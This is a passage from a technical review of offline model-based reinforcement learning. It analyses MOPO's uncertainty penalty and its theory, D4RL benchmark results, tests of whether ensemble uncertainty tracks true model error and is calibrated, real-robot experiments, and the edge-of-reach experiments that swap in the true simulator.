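If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, the value function lies within $\pm r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. It is then one of these functions multiplied by a constant, so

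$$|G(s,a)|\le\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,d(\hat P,P).$$

The distance $d$, which Yu and colleagues call the total variation distance, ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the standard total variation distance. It reaches 2 when two distributions have no outcome in common, because $f$ can be 1 on the outcomes of one and −1 on those of the other. Their appendix mistakenly equates the two definitions. Using the 0-to-1 version in the formula halves the penalty, which makes it too small for the proof unless the task has no negative rewards.

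The MOPO paper also considers the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For deterministic dynamics, this is the distance between the predicted and actual next states, so a prediction that is slightly off counts as a small error. But the argument then needs a limit on how steeply the value function changes between nearby states, and nobody can check such a limit for an unknown function. The paper favors total variation because it only needs bounded rewards.

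Either distance loses information. If the model is wrong about something that doesn't affect future reward, $G$ is zero but the distance isn't, so the policy is still penalized. *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticizes MOPO on similar grounds. It argues that uncertainty about the next state only loosely bounds the error that matters, which is the error in the Bellman equation's value estimate. Its method, MOBILE, bases the penalty on inconsistency in those estimates instead.

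The true dynamics are unknown, so the theory assumes an admissible error estimator, a function $u$ with $d(\hat P,P)\le u(s,a)$ for every state and action. Setting $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ makes $\lambda u$ at least as large as $\gamma|G|$ everywhere. The penalised return $\tilde J(\pi)$, which sums $r-\lambda u$ over rollouts in the model, therefore never exceeds the policy's true return.

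Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return. The main theorem holds for every other policy $\pi$:

$$J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi),\qquad \epsilon_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}u(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The proof is a short chain:

$$J(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde J(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde J(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)\ge J(\pi)-2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

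The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate the return of $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty then subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$.

If $\pi$ is the behaviour policy, the model should be fairly accurate wherever $\pi$ goes, so the penalty is small and MOPO should do at least about as well as the policy that collected the data. If $\pi$ is the best possible policy, the loss depends on how well the model predicts along that policy's path. Because the inequality covers all policies at once, MOPO doesn't need a preset tolerance for model error. The numerical guarantee is still about as weak as MOReL's. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, a $u$ of 0.01 at every step again permits a loss of 198.

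### A graded price and a hard stop

With $\gamma=0.9$ and a maximum reward of 1, $\lambda=0.9/0.1=9$. In the earlier choice between two actions, the safe action A is still worth 5, and the model still predicts a reward of 1 per step forever for action B. MOPO now subtracts $9u$ from B's reward at each step, where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty. If $u$ is 0.10, B's penalised reward is $1-0.9=0.1$ per step and its total is 1.0, so the planner chooses A. If $u$ is 0.05, the penalised reward is 0.55 and the total is 5.5, so it chooses B. The two actions are worth the same when $u$ is about 0.056.

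These errors are small. On MOPO's scale, a $u$ of 0.10 means the model's probability for any event is off by at most 5 percentage points. The penalty is large because the proof must cover the worst case, in which the model assigns all the misplaced probability to an excellent future when it belongs to a disastrous one.

A hard stop gives B a value of either 10, if it counts as known, or −8, if it doesn't. The two methods differ more when the uncertainty is brief. Suppose B has a $u$ of 0.10 on its first step and then leads to familiar states with a reward of 1 per step. Its value under MOPO is $0.1+9=9.1$, well above that of the safe action. Under MOReL, its value is still −8 if that first step counts as unknown. Yu and colleagues describe this as a potential benefit of a soft penalty, since the policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

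If $u$ takes its maximum of 2 on the first step only, MOPO values B at $1-18+9=-8$, the same as HALT. So in this example, a hard stop treats every unknown action as if the model might be completely wrong about it. But MOPO's penalties add up across steps, and a policy penalised by the maximum amount at every step would have a penalised return of −170, although no real return in this example can be below −10.

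### What the code penalises

Nobody has an admissible $u$ for a neural network, so the working algorithm uses

$$u(s,a)=\max_{i}\left\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\right\|_F.$$

Each network in the ensemble predicts a standard deviation for every component of the next state and for the reward. MOPO takes the norm of each network's standard deviations (the square root of the sum of their squares) and uses the largest norm in the ensemble as the penalty. The penalty does not use the networks' mean predictions, so it does not measure how much those predictions differ, though later summaries often describe it as disagreement. Lu and colleagues label it "Max Aleatoric".

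The difference matters in the example of the pushed object because all four models predicted the same standard deviation for the familiar push and the hard one. MOPO would therefore subtract the same penalty for both, even though the models disagreed widely about the hard one. MOPO relies on real networks predicting larger standard deviations away from their training data.

Yu and colleagues wanted to capture both kinds of uncertainty. They reasoned that a learned variance can recover the noise in the environment and that an ensemble helps with lack of data, and they took the maximum over the networks to be cautious. The penalty does not include disagreement between the networks, but disagreement still affects the rollouts. The code picks a network at random to generate each step, so the imagined next states scatter more where the networks disagree.

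They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". The formula for $\lambda$ no longer applies either, since it assumes a difference in probability and a standard deviation has the units of the state. They instead tune $\lambda$, which should be larger where $u$ underestimates the true error and smaller where $u$ overestimates it. For most datasets they tried $\lambda$ at 1 and 5 with rollouts of 1 and 5 steps and kept the combination with the best final performance, so, as with MOReL, the tuning was not truly offline.

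The rest of the algorithm follows model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an online method that trains a policy on short rollouts starting from recorded states. MOPO trains seven networks and generates rollouts with the five that predict held-out data best. Soft actor-critic then trains the policy on batches in which 5% of the transitions are real and the rest come from the rollouts.

### Benchmark results and the weak medium scores

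Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on twelve D4RL datasets. Averaging their scores over the three robots gives the following, with MBPO serving as a version without the penalty:

| Dataset type | MOPO | MBPO | BEAR | BRAC-v | Behaviour cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 20.2 | 14.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 29.4 | 15.3 | 39.8 | 53.0 | 23.9 |
| Medium-replay | 53.2 | 39.8 | 24.1 | 15.9 | 20.5 |
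| Medium-expert | 43.9 | 24.4 | 27.2 | 37.6 | 51.4 |
| All twelve | 36.7 | 23.5 | 26.3 | 30.0 | 25.1 |

MOPO beat MBPO on eleven of the twelve datasets and had the best score of any method on six. The comparison with MBPO is decent evidence for the penalty, although the two methods also differ in other details. MOPO's advantage was greatest on the varied medium-replay data. The paper also describes MOPO as strongest on most of the medium-expert datasets, but its table supports this only for HalfCheetah. On Hopper medium-expert, MOPO scored 23.7, against 56.0 for MBPO and a much higher score for behaviour cloning. Many scores also varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, MOPO's mean was 63.3 with a standard deviation of 38.0.

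On the medium datasets, MOPO was not the best method for any robot, and on Walker2d it scored 17.8 against 81.3 for BRAC-v. Lu and colleagues later kept the same data and basic method, changed only the settings related to uncertainty, and raised the Walker2d medium score to 79.7 and the Hopper medium score from 28.0 to 69.3. Evidently the data held enough information for a good policy, and much of the weakness came from the settings. This casts doubt on Yu and colleagues' plausible suggestion that a single half-trained policy takes too narrow a range of actions for a model to learn dynamics that generalise.

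### Tasks that require leaving the data

The D4RL tasks reward the behaviour that the data-collecting policies were already trying to learn. To test generalisation, Yu and colleagues built two tasks that reward a different behaviour. In halfcheetah-jump, the data come from a robot learning to run, and they rewrote the rewards to add 15 times the height of its body above the starting position. In ant-angle, a four-legged robot had learned to run straight ahead, and the new rewards favour running at 30 degrees to that direction.

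| Task | Best recorded episode | MOPO | MBPO | Best method without a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| halfcheetah-jump | 1809 | 4017 | 2971 | 1070 |
| ant-angle | 2312 | 2531 | 14 | 2333 |

MOPO's result was more impressive on the jumping task, where it earned more than twice the return of the best recorded episode. The average recorded episode earned −1023. On ant-angle, MOPO beat the best recording by only 9%, and BRAC-v, which stays close to the behaviour policy, came within 200 points of MOPO, with standard deviations of nearly 140 for both methods. Both results are harder to interpret because the rollouts used random actions instead of the policy's own. This worked better, perhaps by exploring more unfamiliar states, but it means the policy learned from a broad sample of the model's predictions around the data.

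The MOPO paper tested the limits of this ability by turning the target direction further. At 45 degrees, MOPO earned 2571, compared with 3169 for the best recorded episode. At 60 degrees it earned 841, about the average for the recorded episodes, while the best earned 1954. At 90 degrees its return was negative. The penalty lets a policy go somewhat beyond its data, but the policy does poorly when no recorded episode does well on the new task. In a simulator of HIV treatment, where the task is to choose doses of two drugs, MOPO earned 13,485, more than BEAR's 11,709 but less than the best recorded episode's 15,986.

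### Removing and replacing the penalty

An appendix to *MOPO* reports what happened when the authors removed the penalty or replaced it with something else. The disagreement version charged for the largest distance between any network's mean prediction and the ensemble's average. Another version used the model's true prediction error, taken from the simulator. The entries are average returns, with standard deviations across runs:

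| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted standard deviation | 6406 ± 35 | 1916 ± 611 | 4017 ± 144 | 2531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement | 6449 ± 115 | 1924 ± 752 | 3577 ± 461 | 2256 ± 288 |
| None | 6409 ± 429 | 1421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5625 | 19 ± 49 |
| True error | 6984 ± 148 | – | 3819 ± 136 | – |

The penalty was essential on tasks where the policy had to go outside the data. Without it, performance on ant-angle collapsed, and results on halfcheetah-jump varied enormously from run to run. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, removing the penalty left the average return unchanged and only made it less consistent, so a benchmark score on a dataset like that is a poor test of an uncertainty estimate.

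Predicted standard deviation and disagreement showed no visible difference in performance on the two D4RL datasets. Predicted standard deviation did better on the other two tasks, but only by about one standard deviation of the disagreement runs, so the evidence that it is better is modest. Averaging the networks' standard deviations instead of taking the maximum gave nearly the same result on halfcheetah-jump, 4166 against 4141.

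Yu and colleagues intended the true-error version as an upper limit on what their approach could achieve, and they take the small gap as a sign that their estimate is good. The HalfCheetah medium-replay result is weak evidence for this, because the version with no penalty came about as close to that limit. The jumping task is better evidence, since the penalty matters there and the estimate did as well as the true error. But a penalty can produce a good policy without measuring error accurately, for example by discouraging unusual movements in general. Lu and colleagues compared the estimates with the error directly.

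### Why later papers list higher scores

Recent papers often report MOPO scores far above the original ones. *VIPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 73.0 on HalfCheetah medium and 62.8 on Hopper medium, where the original paper has 42.3 and 28.0. The higher scores come from Sun and colleagues, who retrained MOPO on the v2 datasets.

The newer data are probably only part of the explanation, since moving to v2 raised TD3+BC's score only slightly on HalfCheetah medium and lowered it on Hopper medium. Lu and colleagues showed that settings can make a larger difference. Their own run of MOPO on v0 averaged 34.2 over the twelve datasets, close to the published 36.7. When they searched for the best penalty formula, $\lambda$, rollout length and number of networks for each dataset, the average on the same data rose to 65.2. The best settings often had much longer rollouts, up to 47 steps,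 and heavier penalties. With a single recipe for all datasets, which used 20-step rollouts and adjusted $\lambda$ automatically, the average was 49.0, so a little under half of the gain didn't depend on tuning for each dataset.

Some later papers use these improved settings and still call the method MOPO. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024), for example, bases its MOPO baseline on them and runs it on v2. "MOPO" in a results table can therefore mean the original settings on old data, a retrained version on new data, or a retuned version with a different penalty formula.

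### The penalty on real robots

All of these results come from simulators. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied the penalised reward to two physical robots, a four-legged ANYmal D and a humanoid Unitree G1, which had to walk at a commanded velocity. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before with full-scale tasks.

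The dynamics model, RWM-U, predicts the next observation from the last 32 observations and actions, which span about two-thirds of a second at 50 steps per second. During training it predicts eight steps ahead from its own outputs, so it learns to limit the errors that compound in a rollout. Five prediction heads share one recurrent network and act as the ensemble. The penalty is the variance between the heads' mean predictions, so it measures disagreement, unlike the $u$ in MOPO's code.

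Policy training runs 4096 rollouts in parallel, each lasting 100 steps, or two seconds of predicted walking. Li, Krause and Hutter's version, MOPO-PPO, replaces soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy and is the usual choice for legged robots. In simulation, versions of MOPO that kept soft actor-critic performed reasonably well on a robot arm but much worse at walking, so the penalty is only one reason for the method's success.

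In a test of the uncertainty estimate, the model received real observations for 32 steps and then ran on its own predictions. The prediction error grew over time and disagreement rose with it, while the average predicted standard deviation stayed low. A penalty based on predicted standard deviation would probably have missed most of the growth in error.

The robot experiments also showed the effect of $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.2$, policies earned high rewards in imagination, but on the hardware they walked unsteadily and collided with things. At $\lambda=2.0$, the robots stood still or made small, useless movements, because standing still is highly predictable. A value of 1.0 produced stable walking. Imagined reward alone wouldn't have revealed the problem with the lowest setting, and finding the right value by trial on a robot can cause it to fall.

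The hardware scores for ANYmal D compare policies trained on a million transitions, with different shares of simulated and real data:

| Policy | Normalised score |
| --- | --- |
| MOPO-PPO, all simulated data | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| MOPO-PPO, 20% real data | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| MOPO-PPO, 40% real data | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| MOPO-PPO, 60% real data | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| The policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
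| Online learning in a carefully tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The best mixture clearly beat the policy that collected the data. Its lead over online learning was only 0.03, about the size of its own standard deviation, so it is safer to call the two comparable. The 200,000 real transitions in that mixture correspond to about an hour of walking.

More real data made the policy worse. The simulated data came from the whole training history of a walking policy and included many failures, while the real data came from the finished policy, which seldom stumbled. Li, Krause and Hutter attribute the decline to the real data's lack of variety, because a model trained on few stumbles has little basis for predicting how one begins or how to recover.

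## Testing whether ensemble uncertainty tracks true model error

MOPO's ablations compared uncertainty estimates by the returns of the resulting policies, and quite different estimates produced similar returns. A more direct test compares each estimate with the model's actual error at each step. Lu and colleagues did this in 2021 for two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and later work on penalties builds on their results.

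### Six formulas from one ensemble

Each network $i$ in an ensemble of $N$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a set of standard deviations $\sigma_i$. Lu and colleagues computed six measures from these same outputs:

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max Aleatoric | $\max_i \lVert\sigma_i\rVert$ | predicted variance, so mainly aleatoric uncertainty |
| Max Pairwise Difference | $\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert$ | disagreement, so mainly epistemic uncertainty |
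| Ensemble variance | $\frac1N\sum_i(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2)-\bar\mu^2$ | both |
| Ensemble standard deviation | square root of the ensemble variance | both |
| Log-likelihood variance | $\mathrm{Var}_i\left[\log\hat P_i(s'\mid s,a)\right]$ | a mixture of both |
| Leave-one-out KL | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat P_i,\hat P_{-i})$ | a mixture of both |

MOPO's code uses Max Aleatoric as its penalty, and MOReL's uses Max Pairwise Difference as its signal. Log-likelihood variance measures how much the networks differ on the log-probability of a next state sampled from one of them. Leave-one-out KL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much one randomly chosen network's predicted distribution differs from the combined distribution of the others.

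### Replaying imagined steps in the simulator

In the transfer test, Lu and colleagues trained a model on one D4RL dataset and measured its errors on other datasets for the same robot. For example, a model trained on medium data might be tested on random data. The other datasets contain states that are unfamiliar to the model, but that no optimiser has searched for.

The replay test covers states that an optimiser finds. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the model for 500 iterations without any penalty, and kept the five whose predicted return most exceeded their real return. They then used these policies to generate rollouts in the model. For each imagined step, they loaded the state and action into the MuJoCo simulator, ran it for one step, and took the mean squared difference between the real and predicted next states. Each comparison starts from the imagined state, so it measures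 the error made at that step and not the error accumulated over earlier steps. Some imagined states may be physically impossible, but the simulator accepted nearly all of them after Lu and colleagues clipped extreme values.

This yardstick corresponds to the Wasserstein distance, the alternative in the MOPO paper, and not to the total variation distance in the theorems.

Lu and colleagues report two correlations between each measure and the error. Pearson's correlation $r$ measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation $\rho$ replaces every value with its rank, so it measures only whether larger uncertainty goes with larger error. If the uncertainties are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the errors are 1, 2, 3 and 100, then $\rho$ is 1 but $r$ is 0.79.

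### How the measures compared

The entries below are $\rho$ / $r$, averaged over the datasets:

| Measure | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max Aleatoric | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Max Pairwise Difference | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
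| Ensemble variance | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

The ensemble standard deviation had the best or tied for best rank correlation in every column, but its lead over the MOPO and MOReL penalties was small. The two measures that compare whole distributions did badly, probably because log-probabilities are so sensitive to small changes in the state. If a network predicts a standard deviation of 0.01, moving the sampled state from 0.05 to 0.10 away from the predicted mean lowers the log-probability by 37.5.

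Max Aleatoric performed better than its name suggests because MuJoCo's dynamics are deterministic. The predicted variance therefore mostly reflects how badly the mean fits, so it is a usable estimate of model error here. In a noisy environment, the variance would also include harmless randomness, but Lu and colleagues tested only deterministic environments.

The drop on HalfCheetah between the two tests matters most for offline learning, because replayed rollouts contain the errors that policies exploit. Under a standard Gaussian assumption, a measure with a rank correlation of 0.61 correctly identifies which of two random steps has the larger model error about 72% of the time, compared with about 81% at 0.82. The signal is therefore informative, but it is weakest on the replayed rollouts, where pessimistic methods most need it.

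### Model error and distance from the data

Errors in a rollout come in spikes, so Lu and colleagues also tested how well each measure detects abnormal steps, defined as those with errors in the top 10%, 5% or 1%. They then repeated the test with labels based on the straight-line distance from the imagined state and action to the nearest pair in the offline dataset.

The table shows results for the ensemble standard deviation. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random abnormal step above a random normal one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over possible alarm thresholds. Guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of steps that are abnormal.

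| Abnormal steps | AUROC, model error | AUROC, distance | Average precision, model error | Average precision, distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Top 5% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Uncertainty tracks model error more closely than distance from the data, although the difference nearly disappears for the most distant 1% of steps. The low average precision in the last row shows why a high AUROC can mislead. When only 1% of steps are abnormal, most alarms are false even for a detector with an AUROC of 0.93.

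Prediction error does not always track distance from the training data. In one Hopper rollout, the model's prediction is badly wrong at a step where the state and action closely resemble the training data, but accurate at another step where they are far from it. Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may succeed partly because they can train on such distant but accurate steps, whereas methods that tie the policy to the data would discourage them.

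This makes "out-of-distribution detector" an imprecise name for the signal. The imprecision is harmless in a penalty and may even help, since a policy should be free to use accurate predictions wherever they occur. It could be a serious problem in an alarm on a deployed agent, because a dynamics model may generalise correctly to a state in which the policy has had no training. Low disagreement would then be no evidence that the policy will act well. Lu and colleagues also mention feature collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs to similar internal representations, so disagreement can stay low however unusual the input is.

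The result depends partly on how one measures distance. Straight-line distance in raw coordinates adds joint angles to velocities as if they had the same units, and treats two positions on either side of a wall as close. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build a better distance and use it as the penalty. Their method, GELATO, has an encoder that compresses each state-action pair into a short code $z$, and a decoder $f$ that predicts the next state from the code. The distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them, measured by how much the decoder's output changes along the way:

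$$d(z,z')=\min_{\text{paths}}\ \sum_{k}\lVert f(z_{k+1})-f(z_k)\rVert,$$

where the codes $z_k$ mark very small steps along a path from $z$ to $z'$. The full version also counts changes in the decoder's predicted variance and averages over several decoders, so it still uses an ensemble. The penalty is the average distance to the five nearest pairs in the dataset. In a small maze of four rooms, this distance followed the route an agent would have to walk, while straight-line distance between codes did not.

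GELATO beat MOPO's published return on seven of nine D4RL datasets, scoring 1269 against 518 on Walker2d medium. It lost on HalfCheetah random and on Hopper medium-expert, where it scored 574 against 1063. A version that used straight-line distance between codes beat MOPO on only one dataset. GELATO's gains were clearer on simulated driving tasks, but it ran about five times slower than a method that used the decoder's variance.

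A distance penalty worked well in these results, which seems to conflict with the 2021 finding. But GELATO's distance depends on the learned dynamics, so two inputs with similar predicted outcomes can be close even if their raw coordinates differ. Tennenholtz and Mannor also judged it by policy returns, not by its correlation with simulator error, and compared those returns with MOPO's original, poorly tuned scores. The comparison supports choosing a distance carefully, but it doesn't show that distance predicts error better than disagreement does.

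### Ensemble size, rollout length and penalty weight

Adding networks changes the size of a penalty as well as its quality. A measure that takes a maximum tends to grow, because more networks give more chances for an extreme value. For example, the expected maximum of standard normal draws rises from 1.16 with five draws to 1.54 with ten. The ensemble standard deviation averages over networks and changed least in the experiments, which makes it easier to tune. Lu and colleagues found no best number of networks. Adding more improved the correlation with error in some settings and worsened it in others, and could raise $\rho$ while lowering $r$.

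Over 30,000 imagined trajectories per dataset, median error rose with the length of the rollout in nearly every case. Since a rollout can recover from a spike, a long one is still usable if the penalty catches the spikes. Ni and colleagues give a further reason for long rollouts. After $H$ steps, the learning target for a value estimate is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_j+\gamma^H Q(\hat s_H,\hat a_H).$$

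The last term, the value estimate, is the most prone to overestimation. With $\gamma=0.99$, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.37 after 100, so longer rollouts rely less on it and more on the model's predicted rewards. This helps only if those rewards are accurate.

The retuning that raised MOPO's average score from 34.2 to 65.2 searched over all these settings together. The selected penalty was the ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine of twelve datasets and Max Aleatoric on the other three. The selected number of networks ranged from 6 to 13, and $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 to 39, whereas the original paper had tried only $\lambda$ values of 1 and 5. The improvement was statistically significant on nine datasets. Using the better of two fixed configurations for each dataset gave an average of 57.8, so much of the gain needed little tuning, but even that choice requires real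 returns, which aren't available offline.

Retuning helped less on tasks where a simulated hand manipulates a pen or a hammer. On the expert pen data, retuning raised the score from 15.1 to 50.6, but CQL, which uses no dynamics model, scored 107.0.

The best $\lambda$ also depends on whether the task changes after offline training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that weigh predicted return against uncertainty differently and then continue learning in the real environment. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did best when gravity, friction and rewards changed. A $\lambda$ chosen on the original task can therefore be wrong for a changed one, even if the uncertainty estimate is good.

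### Correct ranking and correct size

Suppose the true errors on four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the uncertainty estimates are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. Both correlations are 1, but every estimate is ten times too small. Now suppose an action has a predicted reward 0.5 higher than the safe option's and a true error of 0.8. With $\lambda=1$, its penalty is only 0.08, so the policy takes it. A penalty equal to the true error would have made it 0.3 worse than the safe option.

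Uncertainty estimates are calibrated if their sizes are correct as well as their ranking. If the model predicts a standard deviation and errors are Gaussian, about 68% of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation and 95% within two. The correlations in the 2021 study can't detect a scaling error, because multiplying every estimate by the same number leaves them unchanged. Lu and colleagues considered this an advantage, since $\lambda$ rescales the penalty anyway. In the example, raising $\lambda$ to 10 solves the problem. MOReL's threshold wouldn't need changing, because it is computed from the ensemble's disagreement on the dataset and would shrink by the same factor. But if the estimates were ten times too small in some states and two times too small in others, no single $\lambda$ would correct both.

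How well a penalty works also depends on more than its size and how it ranks steps. Ensemble variance and standard deviation rank steps almost identically, but variance exaggerates the largest values. In the retuning experiments, variance never did well on Hopper but produced large gains on HalfCheetah.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured ranking and calibration separately on the released version of RWM-U, the model used for the walking ANYmal robot. Over 100-step predictions, ensemble disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. If the errors were Gaussian, the predicted spread would be about 17 times too small. One cause is that the code feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to all five members at every step, which erases their accumulated differences. Letting each member continue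 from its own prediction raised coverage to 33%. Rescaling the spread separately for each prediction length restored the 68% coverage expected within one standard deviation, but not the 95% expected within two, so a single correction factor wasn't enough even at a fixed length.

Singh also found why this model's predicted standard deviation stayed so low in the earlier robot experiments. The code samples a prediction $\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and minimises its squared error. The expected loss is

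$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s'-\mu-\sigma\epsilon)^2\right]=(s'-\mu)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=0$. The failure of predicted variance there came from the training loss, so it doesn't contradict the respectable results for Max Aleatoric in 2021. Singh's measurements cover ten 20-second recordings of one robot, and he trained no policy, so they don't show how much the miscalibration costs in practice.

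Ensembles can also overestimate their uncertainty. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that an ensemble's total spread was too wide for one-step predictions on held-out Hopper data. Each network had already learned a reasonable variance, and the total spread added the variance between the networks' means. Total spread had ranked errors best in 2021, so the measure that ranks errors best may not be the best calibrated.

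Their alternative is a single autoregressive model, which predicts the components of the next state one at a time and uses each as an input for the next:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{j}\hat P_j(s'_j\mid s'_1,\dots,s'_{j-1},s,a).$$

This can capture physical links between components, such as between a joint's angle and its velocity, which the usual network treats as independent once it knows the state and action. The model's own predicted standard deviation serves as the penalty. To measure calibration, they recorded where each real outcome fell within its predicted distribution. For a calibrated model, these positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic gives the largest departure from that pattern:

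| Hopper dataset | KS, autoregressive | KS, ensemble | Score, autoregressive | Score, ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.134 | 0.217 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 0.056 | 0.233 | 67.0 | 14.1 |
| Medium-replay | 0.065 | 0.190 | 70.6 | 29.0 |
| Medium-expert | 0.059 | 0.227 | 64.2 | 32.1 |

The autoregressive model's one-step predictions were better calibrated than the ensemble's on all four datasets, and it produced much better policies on three. But its ten-step predictions were worse calibrated than the ensemble's on three of the four datasets. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that one-step accuracy matters more because soft actor-critic learns from single steps.

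This result challenges the 2021 recommendation to use ensembles, but the evidence comes from only one robot and three random seeds, and the researchers chose each final policy by its real return. The ensemble baseline was also weak. Lu and colleagues had scored 69.3, 90.8 and 105.8 with tuned ensembles on the last three dataset types, though on the older v0 data. A single model can work, but a well-tuned ensemble may work just as well or better.

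Another response is to keep the ensemble and correct its scale. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, does this for an ensemble of value functions, with no dynamics model. The method borrows from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set error limits without assuming a Gaussian or any other distribution. UNIQ sets aside 20% of the dataset and computes the Bellman error $|r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)|$ on each held-out transition. It then finds the limit $\hat q$ that covers 90% of these errors and divides the ensemble's disagreement by it:

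$$u(s)=\frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q}.$$

Where $u$ is large, the learner uses a more cautious value estimate. Conformal calibration guarantees that a new Bellman error from the same distribution falls below $\hat q$ at least 90% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover the disagreement $\sigma(s)$ in any particular state, or states unlike the data. Since $\hat q$ is the same for every state, it doesn't change how states rank by uncertainty. UNIQ thus addresses the scale problem that correlations don't detect, but it can't correct an ensemble that is overconfident in some states and underconfident in others.

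UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL datasets, against a published 81.6 for IQL, the method it extends. The ablations don't show that conformal scaling caused the gain. On Hopper medium-replay, UNIQ scored 59.3 with scaling and 16.1 without it, but the run with scaling also turned off a separate penalty on disagreement. When both runs used the same penalty strength, UNIQ scored 13.7 with scaling and 16.1 without it. Across four datasets at that strength, with one run per dataset, scaling raised the average from 45.2 to 48.0. A version that applied the same level of caution in every state averaged 49.0.

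## Replacing the learned model with the true one: the edge-of-reach experiments

MOReL, MOPO and their successors assume that offline model-based learning fails because the learned model is wrong. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing the learned model with a perfect one.

The edge-of-reach experiments test the assumption that model error is the whole problem. If it is, performance should improve as the model improves and be best when the model has no error. Replacing the learned model with the simulator creates this ideal case. Every uncertainty penalty then falls to zero, because there is no ensemble disagreement and, since MuJoCo is deterministic, no predicted variance. This leaves the procedure that most of these methods share, in which soft actor-critic learns from short rollouts that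 start in recorded states. If the assumption holds, this procedure with perfect predictions should do at least as well as a penalised method with an imperfect model.

On most datasets it did far worse. The table shows D4RL scores for MOBILE, the method of Sun and colleagues that penalises inconsistent value estimates, and for RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose:

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
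| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
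| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

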